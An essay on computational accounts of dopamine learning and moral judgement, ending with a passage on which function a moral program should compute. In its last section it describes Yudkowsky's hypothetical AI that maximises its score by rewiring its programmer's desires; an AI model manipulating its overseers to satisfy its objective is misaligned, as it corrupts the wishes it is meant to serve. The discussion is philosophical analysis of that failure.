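Stored values are quick to use but slow to correct. Someone who has had years of good lunches at a café may still head there the day after it closes down. A planner instead uses a model of what each action leads to, so it can choose differently as soon as the model changes. The General Problem Solver used its list of actions in much the same way. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* describes a similar division in psychology, between automatic responses to a stimulus and goal-directed learning about what an action brings.

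The two methods often lead to the same behaviour in ordinary conditions. To tell them apart, an experimenter can teach a rat that the left lever brings food pellets and the right lever brings sugar solution, let it eat its fill of pellets, and then offer both levers without delivering any food. The stored value of pressing left is still high, because the rat has never pressed that lever on a full stomach. A planner can work out that pressing left leads to pellets, which it no longer wants, and press right instead. Rats can do this, but after long training with a single lever they may go on pressing for a food they no longer want, which psychologists regard as the mark of a habit.

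A different experiment swaps the foods, so that the left lever brings sugar and the right one pellets. If the rat likes both equally, it gets as much value as it expected, so δ is zero and temporal-difference learning changes nothing. But the food itself is unexpected, so a planner needs to revise its model. *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning* reports that rats with a damaged pathway between the thalamus and the striatum (the larger structure that contains the accumbens) could not learn the swap accurately and pressed both levers equally when tested. So the brain seems to use errors in predicting what will happen as well as errors in predicting how good it will be.

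### Ramps, rivals and signals that carry more than value

In some tasks, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it has collected many times. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay in The Transmitter from the laboratory behind a rival theory, explains why this is a problem. An error late in one run should raise the values of earlier moments on the next, reducing the late error until the ramp disappears. This sometimes happens. In *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, Collins, Greenfield and colleagues (2016) found that ramps in rats gave way with training to a brief rise at the earliest sign of reward. But in some navigation tasks, the ramps persist long after the animals have mastered the task.

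Experiments in a virtual corridor count against the suggestion that the ramp is value itself, which rises as the reward gets closer. When experimenters suddenly moved mice forward, longer jumps produced larger dopamine bursts even though all the jumps ended at the same place. A pure value signal would depend only on where the mouse ended up, whereas an error signal would also depend on where it started.

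A proposal from 2026 explains the ramps by combining stored values with values that the brain infers from a map of its surroundings. The equation becomes δ = *r* + γ*V*mixed(*s*′) − *V*stored(*s*), where *V*mixed is a weighted average of the inferred and stored values. Suppose a mouse knows from its map how far away the water is but has not yet stored any values. The water is worth 1 and lies just beyond the last of four places, whose inferred values are 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. If the inferred values have half the weight, the errors on entering the four places are 0.20, 0.26, 0.32 and 0.40. This ramp flattens as the stored values approach the inferred ones.

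This fits an experiment in which ramps shrank over long training and returned when the experimenters swapped a large and a small reward. It also explains why finding a reward in a maze raises the next ramp even if the animal returns by another route, since the map applies to every route. In simulations, stored values improved faster with this equation than with ordinary temporal-difference learning. If the proposal is right, habits and plans are less separate than they look, because planning trains the habits. The proposal doesn't specify how the brain infers values from its map or decides how much weight to give those values. It predicts that silencing the pathway from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons should abolish the ramps, so finding that they persist could refute it.

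Other findings suggest that dopamine signals more than an error about value. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, dopamine neurons first respond briefly to any striking or new stimulus, and then to its value. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, report that groups of dopamine neurons signal what the unexpected event was. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, but the cues did not gain value as the standard theory predicts they should. This kind of learning is closer to building a model than to storing a value.

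Some rivals give dopamine a different job. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* argues that it sets how fast an animal learns, which would make it more like α than δ. The theory behind the Transmitter essay starts from looking back. Someone who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant searches their memory for a cause and then avoids the place. Similarly, an animal that gets a reward could ask how often a tone came before such rewards, and turn the answer into a prediction by Bayes' rule:

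P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

Suppose that in 100 minutes there were 10 rewards and 18 tones, and that a tone preceded 9 of the rewards. The chance that a tone will be followed by a reward is then 0.9 × 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.5.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this theory. Mice were taught that a tone predicted sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. They took 94 trials on average to learn with the short gap and about nine with the long one, so both groups needed about the same total training time. When only half the tones brought a reward, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. The retrospective theory predicts these results because the animal updates its association only when a reward arrives, and it learns more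 from each reward the longer it has been since the last one. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, α is a free parameter that doesn't depend on that time. Burke and colleagues could improve the fit by adding this dependence by hand, but they regard that as ad hoc. Their own rule was less accurate with an hour between trials, when mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

The same study found that responses to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, while dips at missing rewards took about 107. In the table above, both effects depend on *V*(tone), so they should grow together. But Qian and colleagues ran the retrospective theory with about 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the difference between announced and unannounced water. Since neither side's tested models explain both experiments, it would be premature to say that the brain runs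 either algorithm exactly as written.

The Transmitter essay also criticises temporal-difference learning as a family of models with almost unlimited freedom in choosing the states, so that when one version fails, its supporters can always try another. This is a reasonable worry about the family, though particular versions clearly can fail and have. The claim that the brain runs some algorithm or other is even harder to refute, since both sides in this dispute already accept it, and some philosophers have argued that it is hard to refute because it is empty.

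### Is a wall running the program too?

Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computing machine with a fixed number of states. Given three coins, a machine that checks whether the number of coins is even goes through the states Even, Odd, Even, Odd. A wall warming in the sun might be at 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees at four successive minutes. If we call the wall "Even" at 20.0 and 20.2 degrees and "Odd" at 20.1 and 20.3, it has gone through the same states as the machine. John Searle similarly concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer who assigns the symbols.

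The philosopher David Chalmers and others reply that the states of a computing system must cause one another in the way the program requires, even for inputs the system never received. A fourth coin would have returned the machine to Even and made it write Y, but it would not have affected the wall. Putnam labels the wall's states after they have occurred, and the coins have no connection to its temperature.

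This reply still leaves every causal system computing something, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so defenders of a mechanistic account, such as Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, also require that computing be the system's function and that its parts and their interactions explain the result. The work on D1 neurons largely meets this standard. Campbell and colleagues varied the input and measured the output, and a model that took a single temporal difference explained about 81 per cent of the variation in dopamine release in held-out data. A model without that step did worse, and repeating the step brought no improvement. No one could do the same with the wall and the coins. It is less certain that computing the error is the circuit's function, because that depends on what the rest of the brain does with the signal. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa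 that this is still an open question.

### Brains without software

Apart from arguments based on Gödel's theorems, the main objections are that brains are built and work too differently from computers for the comparison to hold. An engineer can replace a laptop's program without changing its hardware, but learning changes the brain's own connections. Even the discount factor, γ, may be part of the wiring. Campbell and colleagues suggest that it depends on the balance between a quick excitatory effect on dopamine neurons and a slower inhibitory one, and they estimate it at about 0.53 per second. If they are right, changing γ in a mouse would mean altering the circuit, whereas a programmer could simply type a new number.

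This is a good objection to the slogan that the mind is the brain's software, but a weak one to the view that the brain computes, because many computing devices have no separate software. The machine for checking coins follows a table that its builder could wire in permanently, and only a universal machine needs to read its instructions from a tape. On the mechanistic account, whether a device computes depends on how its parts work together.

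A more difficult objection is that brains change continuously, whereas an algorithm is a list of separate steps. Campbell and colleagues describe the circuit with a continuous equation, in which the error is the current reward, plus the rate at which value is changing, plus value multiplied by the logarithm of γ (a negative number, since γ is below 1). The equation has no separate steps. Neurons either fire or stay silent, which looks digital, but the timing of their firing varies continuously, and Piccinini and Sonya Bahar have argued that the brain's computation is neither fully digital nor fully analogue. If they are right, the brain may compute without, strictly speaking, running an algorithm. A program could still approximate the brain's activity using very short time steps, so this objection gives little reason to think that a program could not reproduce the behaviour.

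Other critics say the theory ignores the body. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady speed, without ever calculating where it will land. Mechanists reply that a physical computation always depends on more than its computational properties, so explaining it also means explaining the neurons, and often the body. This seems right, but it means accepting part of the critics' point, because the more the fielder's legs and the path of the ball contribute to the catch, the less the brain has to compute. Only a detailed study of each skill can show how much the brain computes.

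### What a good fit establishes

A forecaster's program can match a storm's behaviour, though the storm computes nothing. Jerry Fodor held that a program explains what a person does only if it also goes through the same process as the person. The dopamine recordings raised the same problem. According to the Transmitter essay, the signal in the retrospective theory resembles a reward prediction error in common tasks, so the classic pattern fit both theories. To distinguish them, researchers had to find situations in which their predictions differ, such as announced and unannounced water, and to interfere with the circuit.

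These experiments give strong evidence that a circuit in mice compares successive predictions of reward, much as the equation requires, but this is only one part of pursuing a goal. The evidence on planning is weaker, because even the proposal that explains the ramps assumes that the brain can infer values from a map. People's plans can also involve promises and laws, and the mice's task of reaching water at the end of a corridor included nothing comparable.

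Temporal-difference learning also takes the reward as given. Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Researchers have used similar equations to study how people learn which of their actions harm others, but there too the harm has to count as bad before the learning can start. The algorithm would work the same way for a person who found helping strangers rewarding as for one who enjoyed hurting them.

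## Is human moral judgement the output of a computation?

People can learn from reward which of their acts lead to harm, but a verdict of right or wrong depends on more than the harm. A man who trips and knocks a stranger down the stairs may cause the same injuries as a man who pushes her, yet hardly anyone would judge the two men alike. If the brain computes such verdicts, it should be possible to work out what information it uses and how. Psychologists have proposed several answers and tested some of them with electric shocks, drugs and brain scans.

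### Moral grammar

Most English speakers notice that "the red big bus" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule it breaks. Noam Chomsky and other linguists explain such abilities with unconscious rules that give every sentence a structure. The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks moral judgement works similarly. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) argues that the mind must contain rules that give each act a structure before we judge it. He also argues that people know more about right and wrong than they could have learned from experience, so part of this knowledge is probably innate, though he claims only modest support for its being innate.

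The usual test cases involve a runaway trolley, or tram, that is about to kill five workers. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the Footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but most people allow the first act and condemn the second.

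Mikhail explains the difference with two rules from the law. The prohibition of battery forbids harmful contact with people who have not consented to it. The principle of double effect makes an exception if the harm is only a side effect of pursuing something good, the good outweighs the harm, and there is no better way to achieve it. Applied to Footbridge, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Put the events in causal order. The bystander pushes the man, he falls, the trolley hits him, the trolley stops, and the five survive.
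2. Mark the good and bad effects. The man's death is bad, and the survival of the five is good.
3. Infer the intention. Without evidence of malice, assume that the bystander is aiming at the good effect. Anything on the causal path to it is a means, and anything off the path is a side effect. The push and the collision are both on the path.
4. Apply the rules. The push and the collision are harmful contact without consent. They are means, so double effect does not excuse them, and the act is forbidden.

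In the Switch case, throwing the switch turns the trolley, which saves the five. The collision with the lone worker is not on this path to the good effect, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. His death is therefore a side effect, and the act is permitted.

These steps require no moral insight once someone has supplied the causes and marked the effects as good or bad. The verdicts also match what most people say. In Mikhail's surveys, 90 per cent thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and 92 per cent thought it wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy person whose organs would save five others.

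Other cases fit less well. Suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will stop only if it hits the lone worker. Hitting him is now a means of saving the five, as it is when the bystander pulls a lever to drop a man through a trapdoor in the bridge, but people judge these two cases differently. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's rival theory, judgements also depend on whether the bystander pushes the victim with his own muscles. This does not explain the difference, since he pushes nobody in either case. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, admits that the theory is incomplete but knows of none that fits the data better.

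*John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* raises the more basic objection that Mikhail has not shown how the processes he describes would produce an "ought". The last step of the procedure attaches the label "forbidden" to the act, but a program could attach any label. When people think an act is forbidden, they tend to feel angry with whoever does it and guilty if they do it themselves. Some psychologists think moral judgement begins with such feelings.

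### Does feeling come first?

In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed social intuitionism, the view that a moral judgement is usually a quick, automatic reaction and that people reason afterwards, mainly to defend it to others. May, Workman and colleagues review the evidence in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*. In one kind of study, researchers ask about acts that are offensive but harm nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating a pet that a car has run over. Most people condemn these acts but cannot give a good reason.

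Split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, also make up reasons. In one experiment, one half of a patient's brain saw a snowy house and the other a chicken's claw. The patient picked out pictures of a shovel and a chicken, then explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

These findings are a good reason to distrust people's explanations of their own verdicts, but they are only weak evidence against moral grammar, which also holds that the rules are unconscious. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes how defenders of moral grammar reply to Haidt. A judgement depends on who did what to whom, and with what intention, so the mind must work this out before any feeling can respond to it. Someone who sees the stranger fall down the stairs gets angry with the man only if they think he pushed her.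 The reply seems right, but feeling could still take the last step, from "he hurt her on purpose" to "that was wrong".

Brain damage gives mixed evidence about that last step. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind and above the eyes, have weaker emotional reactions and struggle to make everyday decisions. According to May and colleagues, these patients still give generally normal answers about what someone should do in an imagined situation. But other studies found that they were more willing than most people to sacrifice one person to save several. So people can make many moral judgements with little feeling, but feeling seems to affect the answer in cases like Footbridge.

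Greene's brain scans suggested a similar division. Areas associated with emotion, including the amygdala, were more active when people considered "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge, and areas associated with deliberate reasoning were more active for "impersonal" ones such as Switch. Greene concluded that automatic emotional responses and controlled reasoning compete to produce the verdict. But Mikhail points out in *Any Animal Whatever* that most of the personal dilemmas involved serious legal wrongs, such as battery and homicide, while few of the impersonal ones did. The scans might therefore show how the brain responds to violent crime. May and colleagues add that the distinction was based largely on a difference in reaction times that a handful of dilemmas produced.

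In a more informative experiment, the psychologist Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the temporoparietal junction, an area that helps people understand what others believe and intend. Participants then judged failed attempts at harm more leniently, as if they gave more weight to the lack of injury and less to the intention. We would expect this if the brain judges an act by combining estimates of the intention and the harm, and the pulses degraded the estimate of the intention.

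Haidt may be right that the feeling usually comes before the reasons, but the judgement can still be a computation, since the feeling may itself result from one. The dopamine signal, for example, seems to depend on a subtraction but not on conscious reasoning. May and colleagues think the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is probably a place where the brain weighs gut feelings against other considerations, rather than the source of those feelings. If so, horror at the push could be one of the values the brain combines to reach a judgement. The evidence that strong feeling alone drives judgement has also weakened. One analysis of many studies found little sign that unrelated disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell, makes moral judgements harsher, and none after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

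### Stored values for harmful acts

The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett have each suggested that such a feeling might get its value from past experience. Their accounts distinguish habits, which rely on stored values, from planning. Pushing people has usually led to tears and punishment, so the act itself acquires a low value, and pushing the man off the bridge feels wrong even to someone who accepts that it would save four lives overall. Pulling a switch has no such history, so planning has more influence on the verdict. This would explain why many people are distressed when an experimenter asks them to shoot someone with a fake gun. They know that nobody will get hurt, but shooting at a person still has a low stored value.

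*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people rely more on stored values when their choices could hurt someone else. Participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own coloured zone about 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other picture's zone. They then made a second choice in that zone, which led to a shock or no shock, for themselves in some rounds and for a stranger in others.

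Suppose that picture A usually leads to the blue zone and picture B to the yellow one. A participant chooses A, lands in the yellow zone by bad luck, and the stranger gets a shock. Someone who relies on stored values switches to B next time, because the shock followed A. A planner sticks with A, because the shock came from the yellow zone and B usually leads there.

The 36 people in the analysis used a mixture of the two methods. On a scale where 0 means relying only on stored values and 1 means only planning, the average weight was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. The difference came from extra switching after the stranger had received a shock, so paying less attention to someone else's pain does not fully explain it. The difference was small, though, and the pictures meant nothing to the participants before the experiment.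 The result supports the idea that people use stored values to avoid hurting others, but it does not show that stored values explain the verdict on Footbridge.

### The price of a shock

Crockett's other experiments measured how much people care about harm. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) asked 175 volunteers, in two studies, to choose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. Each volunteer made 172 choices. The volunteer always received the money, but the shocks went either to the volunteer or to an anonymous stranger. The researchers set the shocks at a level each person found mildly painful, and a computer picked one decision to carry out at the end.

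The model gives the more harmful option a value, Δ*V*, compared with the other option:

Δ*V* = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*

Here Δ*m* is the extra money and Δ*s* the number of extra shocks. The harm-aversion parameter κ lies between 0 and 1, and each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. A second equation turns the value into the probability of choosing the harmful option:

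P(harmful option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ*V*))

The larger β is, the more consistently the person chooses the option with the higher value. The full model also gives losses more weight than gains. PsyPost reported that, on average, people in an earlier experiment by Crockett's group, *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, would pay 40p to spare a stranger one shock but wanted 50p to inflict an extra one.

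In the 2015 study, volunteers who took a placebo valued a shock at about 35p if they would receive it and 44p if the stranger would. If we count money in pounds and ignore the extra weight on losses, these prices correspond to a κ of about 0.26 for oneself and 0.31 for the stranger. Suppose such a volunteer can earn £4 more by accepting ten more shocks.

| Who gets the shocks | Δ*V* | Chance of accepting, if β = 5 |
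|---|---|---|
| the volunteer | 0.74 × 4 − 0.26 × 10 = 0.36 | 86 per cent |
| the stranger | 0.69 × 4 − 0.31 × 10 = −0.34 | 15 per cent |

The full model correctly predicted 84 per cent of choices in one study and 85 per cent in the other. Drugs also changed κ. Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, raised the price of a shock to 60p for oneself and 73p for the stranger. It did not change people's pain thresholds or the extra weight they gave to losses. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, reduced the difference between self and stranger, though this effect was weaker.

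The experiment measured what people do, not what they think is right. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a follow-up in which participants judged other people's choices in the same task. They blamed the chooser more when the choice caused more extra shocks, and less when it earned more extra money. Extra shocks and extra money therefore influenced both the decisions and the judgements, and had opposite effects in each.

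People do not always put a stranger's pain before their own. In a 2025 study, *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, this preference disappeared when the choice was about losing money instead of gaining it. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, found that people would give up money to spare someone else shocks, but cared more about harm to themselves than about benefits to the other person. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, only 15 of 47 participants kept more than half the shocks when dividing them between themselves and someone else. Harm aversion therefore varies with the situation. A model that covered all these experiments would need to include how people see the choice.

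### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, though a single vote almost never changes the result of a national election. Neither the harm done nor a history of punishment explains this judgement. When asked why, people often reply, "What if everybody did that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that people are asking what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone actually did it, which would make it wrong to be a dentist, since a society made up only of dentists would collapse. Most people don't want to be dentists, so no harm comes from everyone feeling free to become one.

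In the main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. The fish will survive if one or two people use it, but will die out if more than seven do. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook. He has spoken to all the others and knows that none of them will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to, but hold back because they are worried about the fish. John's use of the hook has the same consequences in both versions, and there is no rule against it.

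The model compares *U*(0), how well things go for the whole group if nobody uses the hook, with *U*(*n*), how well they go if all *n* people who want to use it do so:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + *b*))

The number τ sets how much the difference matters, and *b* sets how strict people are when there is no difference. Suppose *U*(0) = 0, τ = 2 and *b* = −1. If nobody else wants the hook, *U*(*n*) is also about 0, and the chance of an "acceptable" verdict is 73 per cent. If everyone wants it and the fish would die out, *U*(*n*) might be −1, and the chance falls to 27 per cent.

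Other ways of judging John lead to different predictions:

| Question people might ask | Does it matter how many others want the hook? | Does it matter whether the lake has a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen if John uses it? | no | no |
| Is there a rule against it? | no | no |
| How many people refuse to use it? | possibly | no |
| What if everyone felt free to use it? | yes | yes |

When nobody else was interested, 76 per cent of participants found John's act acceptable, compared with 44 per cent when everyone was. A second experiment kept the number of interested people the same and varied whether the lake had a limit. When there was no limit, 93 per cent found the act acceptable, compared with 51 per cent when there was one. Only the last question in the table predicts both results.

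A third experiment tested whose welfare counts. John now runs a tour boat, and a new engine oil would increase his profits. The fishermen could profit from it too, but if they all used it the fish would die out, which would not hurt John's business. Some followers of Kant hold that an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone did it. John's act is not wrong by that standard, but 71 per cent of participants found it acceptable when the fishermen were not interested in the oil and only 42 per cent when they were. So participants were thinking about what would happen to everyone on the lake.

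Not everyone judges in this way. In a fourth experiment, participants judged the hook story six times with different numbers of interested people. Of these participants, 55 per cent always found John's act acceptable, 18 per cent never did, and 27 per cent changed their verdict with the number. In this last group, acceptance dropped most sharply around the lake's limit, as the model predicts. The evidence from children is weaker. Children aged four to eleven were more likely to let a boy take a stone from a path when no other child wanted one, but of the 180 who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer to each.

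Many participants also failed the comprehension checks, including about four in ten in the first of these experiments. That may be because the story is hard to believe. In real life, someone who saw John's bigger catch might well buy the hook too. The researchers had to exclude people who doubted that the others would hold back, even though this doubt was a sensible reason to object to the hook.

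### Jumping the queue

Universalisation can create a new rule, and it may also help people decide when they can break an existing one. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied the rule against jumping queues in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022). They kept the answers of 301 of 407 people, each of whom judged a series of cases set at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security. In one case, a customer eating soup at the deli drops his spoon and needs another. Participants also estimated how long he would delay the queue, how much he would benefit, how much the others would lose, and what would happen if people could always jump the queue for that reason.

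A program that applied only the rule "wait your turn" would send the man with the soup to the back of the queue. Awad and colleagues propose that people normally apply the rule quickly and without much thought, but can stop to think about the outcome or about what everyone could agree to. In their example, people at a deli usually let someone skip the queue for a glass of tap water but not for a soda. Serving either might take the same time, so the delay does not explain the difference, but the number of people who want each one might. If everyone who wanted a soda felt free to go to the front, there would soon be no queue, whereas few people go to a deli for tap water.

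The researchers want to build these exceptions into a program as conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat. They stress that they are studying what people think is right, which may differ from what is right.

### Cheap substitutes for agreement

Resource-rational contractualism is a theory of what determines whether people follow rules, add up outcomes or universalise when they make a moral judgement. Contractualists hold that the right thing to do is what everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Getting everyone to agree takes far too long for most decisions, so the theory holds that people use quicker methods that usually give a similar answer. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) recommend the same approach for AI systems in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*.

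People can save effort by imagining the negotiation instead of holding it. Someone who has run out of coffee may take a little from a colleague's desk because she is sure he would agree, since he will want some of hers one day. Universalising takes even less effort, because people ignore individual differences and consider only what would happen if everyone had the same freedom. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, counts it as contractualist reasoning because it resembles working out what everyone could accept. Following a rule left behind by earlier agreements takes the least effort.

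Levine, Franklin and colleagues measure how good an arrangement is by multiplying together what each person gains from it, a method that comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. The best way to decide is the one with the highest expected result after subtracting the cost of deciding:

expected value of (gain₁ × gain₂ × … × gain*ₙ* − cost of deciding)

Suppose two flatmates have a rule that they take turns to wash up. On a normal evening, following the rule gives each of them a gain of 3 and takes almost no effort to apply, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. Discussing whose turn it should be might lead to a slightly better arrangement, with gains of 4 and 3, but the effort of discussion subtracts 5, so it scores 4 × 3 − 5 = 7, and they should follow the rule. If one of them has broken her arm, the rule might give her a gain of only 1. Its score then falls to 1 × 3 = 3, and they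 should discuss whose turn it should be.

This is an attractive explanation of why people usually obey rules without thinking and yet know when not to. But the flatmates cannot use the formula without first estimating how the discussion would turn out, which takes some of the effort they hoped to save. People might instead learn from experience which signs, such as a broken arm, mean that a rule should be reconsidered. The fishing experiments show that people judge in different ways, but they do not show that people choose between those ways by weighing accuracy against effort. To test that, researchers could vary how much time people have or how much is at stake, and see whether people's method changes as the formula predicts.

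### Predicting a verdict and producing it

The harm-aversion model predicts about five choices in six, but two different processes in the brain could lead to the same choices. The volunteer who values avoiding a shock at 35p for herself and about 45p for the stranger turns down £4 for giving the stranger ten shocks. She may find the stranger's pain worse than her own, so that the ten shocks are as bad to her as losing £4.50. Or she may find both pains equally bad, at £3.50 for ten shocks, but value money from hurting someone else at only 78p in the pound, which makes the £4 worth £3.12 to her. In both cases she refuses any offer below about 45p for each shock to the stranger, and κ is the same.

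Crockett's group used brain scans to distinguish these possibilities. Yu and colleagues report that in people who were more reluctant to hurt the stranger than themselves, the dorsal striatum, an area involved in valuing rewards, responded less to money earned from the stranger's pain. The researchers found no area that responded more to the stranger's pain in these people. That supports the second explanation, which also fits the finding that fewer people put others first when dividing shocks with no money at stake. The evidence is still correlational, and nobody has shown that changing the response in the striatum changes the choice.

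Moral grammar is further from describing what the brain does. Mikhail deliberately works at the highest of Marr's three levels, which concerns what the mind computes, and expects to learn more there than from studying the brain's mechanisms. Even if the two legal rules matched people's verdicts on every trolley case, the brain might reach those verdicts without representing battery or double effect, just as the workers in the earlier example could divide their pay by multiplying or by dealing out coins. Experiments such as Young's, which disrupt one input and leave the others intact, are the best way to find out which steps the brain takes.

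These experiments all compare one computation with another, and it is hard to see how an experiment could compare a computation with a form of judgement that no procedure could capture. The equations for harm aversion and universalisation give only the probability of each answer, so they treat whatever they fail to predict as chance. Someone who believes that moral judgement goes beyond any procedure could argue that it accounts for what the equations miss. This seems unlikely for choices between pounds and shocks, which call for little insight. A role for such judgement is more plausible in the part of the task that the experimenters did for the participants. They told participants how many people wanted the hook and how many hooks the lake could bear, whereas someone actually on holiday there would first have to realise that the fish might run out.

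## Which function would a moral program have to compute?

When everyone on the lake would like the new hook, 44 per cent of people find it acceptable for John to use it. A program that returned this figure would accurately describe people's judgments, but it would not answer John's question of whether he may use the hook. To answer that, someone has to choose which function the program should compute.

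### Three candidates

The program could return people's actual verdicts, perhaps those of the majority, or the verdicts they would give if they had full information and had thought the matter through. It could also return the moral facts, if any hold regardless of what people think. The essay *morality is objective* defines moral realism as the view that some do. Realists hold that some moral truths are like the fact that someone has arms, which is true whatever anybody thinks, and unlike the tastiness of ice cream, which depends on who is eating it.

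Imagine a village whose people condemn theft, punish a woman for causing a drought by witchcraft, and enslave prisoners of war. If they learned what causes droughts, they would let the woman go. But suppose that nothing they could learn or think of would turn them against slavery, and that slavery is wrong all the same.

| Act | Actual verdict | Verdict after full information and reflection | Moral fact |
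|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a neighbour's goat | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Punishing the "witch" | right | wrong | wrong |
| Enslaving prisoners | right | right | wrong |

These are three different functions, and all are computable for a short list like this, so computability gives no reason to prefer one. Surveys could supply the first column of verdicts, but a program built on it would give the same verdict on the witch as the villagers did. The last column would be the best to have, but there is no agreed method for finding out what belongs in it.

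That makes the middle column attractive. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known more.

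### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained that writers on morality pass from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. The argument "Most people condemn pushing the man off the bridge, so it is wrong to push him" needs another premise, such as "Whatever most people condemn is wrong." That premise is itself a moral claim, and the example of the village makes it hard to believe.

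A better description of the brain would not settle which function a moral program has to compute. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so gets 26 for 52 − 38. A psychologist could describe this procedure completely and predict every answer the child will give, but the correct answer is still 14.

*The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky 2008) separates the two questions in the same way. Cognitive science studies how the brain comes to label acts "right", but what is right is a moral question, and someone who thinks about it may reject some of the brain's labels. For example, a person who feels disgust at interracial marriage may reflect that it hurts nobody if both partners consent. Yudkowsky therefore rejects any general rule of trusting one's moral intuitions. But the person overrules the disgust because of other moral convictions, which come from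 the same brain.

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness cannot be the same as any natural property. We can know, for example, that people would approve of something after reflection and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore's conclusion does not follow, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's view, similarly replies that two things can be identical even if it takes long thought to see it. This means rightness could be what people would approve of after reflection, but it does not show that it is.

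### An AI that does what its maker wants

After reading *The Meaning of Right*, the philosopher Toby Ord offered Yudkowsky this summary: "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed." Yudkowsky rejected it in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky 2008), where he considered what would happen if someone built an AI to follow the principle "Do what I want."

Suppose the programmer mildly wants paintings, which are hard to make, while iron is easy to get. With paintings and iron in place of Yudkowsky's X and Y, the AI scores outcomes like this:

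| What the programmer wants | 20 paintings exist | 30 lumps of iron exist |
|---|---|---|
| paintings, mildly | 20 | 0 |
| iron, strongly | 0 | 60 |

The AI can score 20 by producing the paintings, or 60 by altering the programmer's brain so that she craves iron and then supplying iron.

Yudkowsky considers several repairs. If the strength of the programmer's desire did not affect the score, the AI would still do best by making her want something it was certain to deliver. A ban on changing her would stop the AI from talking to her, since conversation changes people. If only particular methods were banned, the AI would look for others. Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody can patch the design is too strong. A commenter suggested an obvious patch, defining the programmer's wants as they were before anyone switched the AI on, and this removes the reward for altering her. But it also preserves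 her mistakes. If a slave-owner had switched on such an AI in 1800, it would still be serving a slave-owner's wishes today.

Yudkowsky argues that the AI is answering the wrong question, and he explains this with two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, the first calculator works out the sum of 2 and 3, while the second works out what it is about to display. Only 5 is correct on the first, but any number is correct on the second, because if it displays 7, 7 is what it was about to display. An AI that does what its maker wants is like the second calculator, since it can make any outcome a success by changing what its maker wants.

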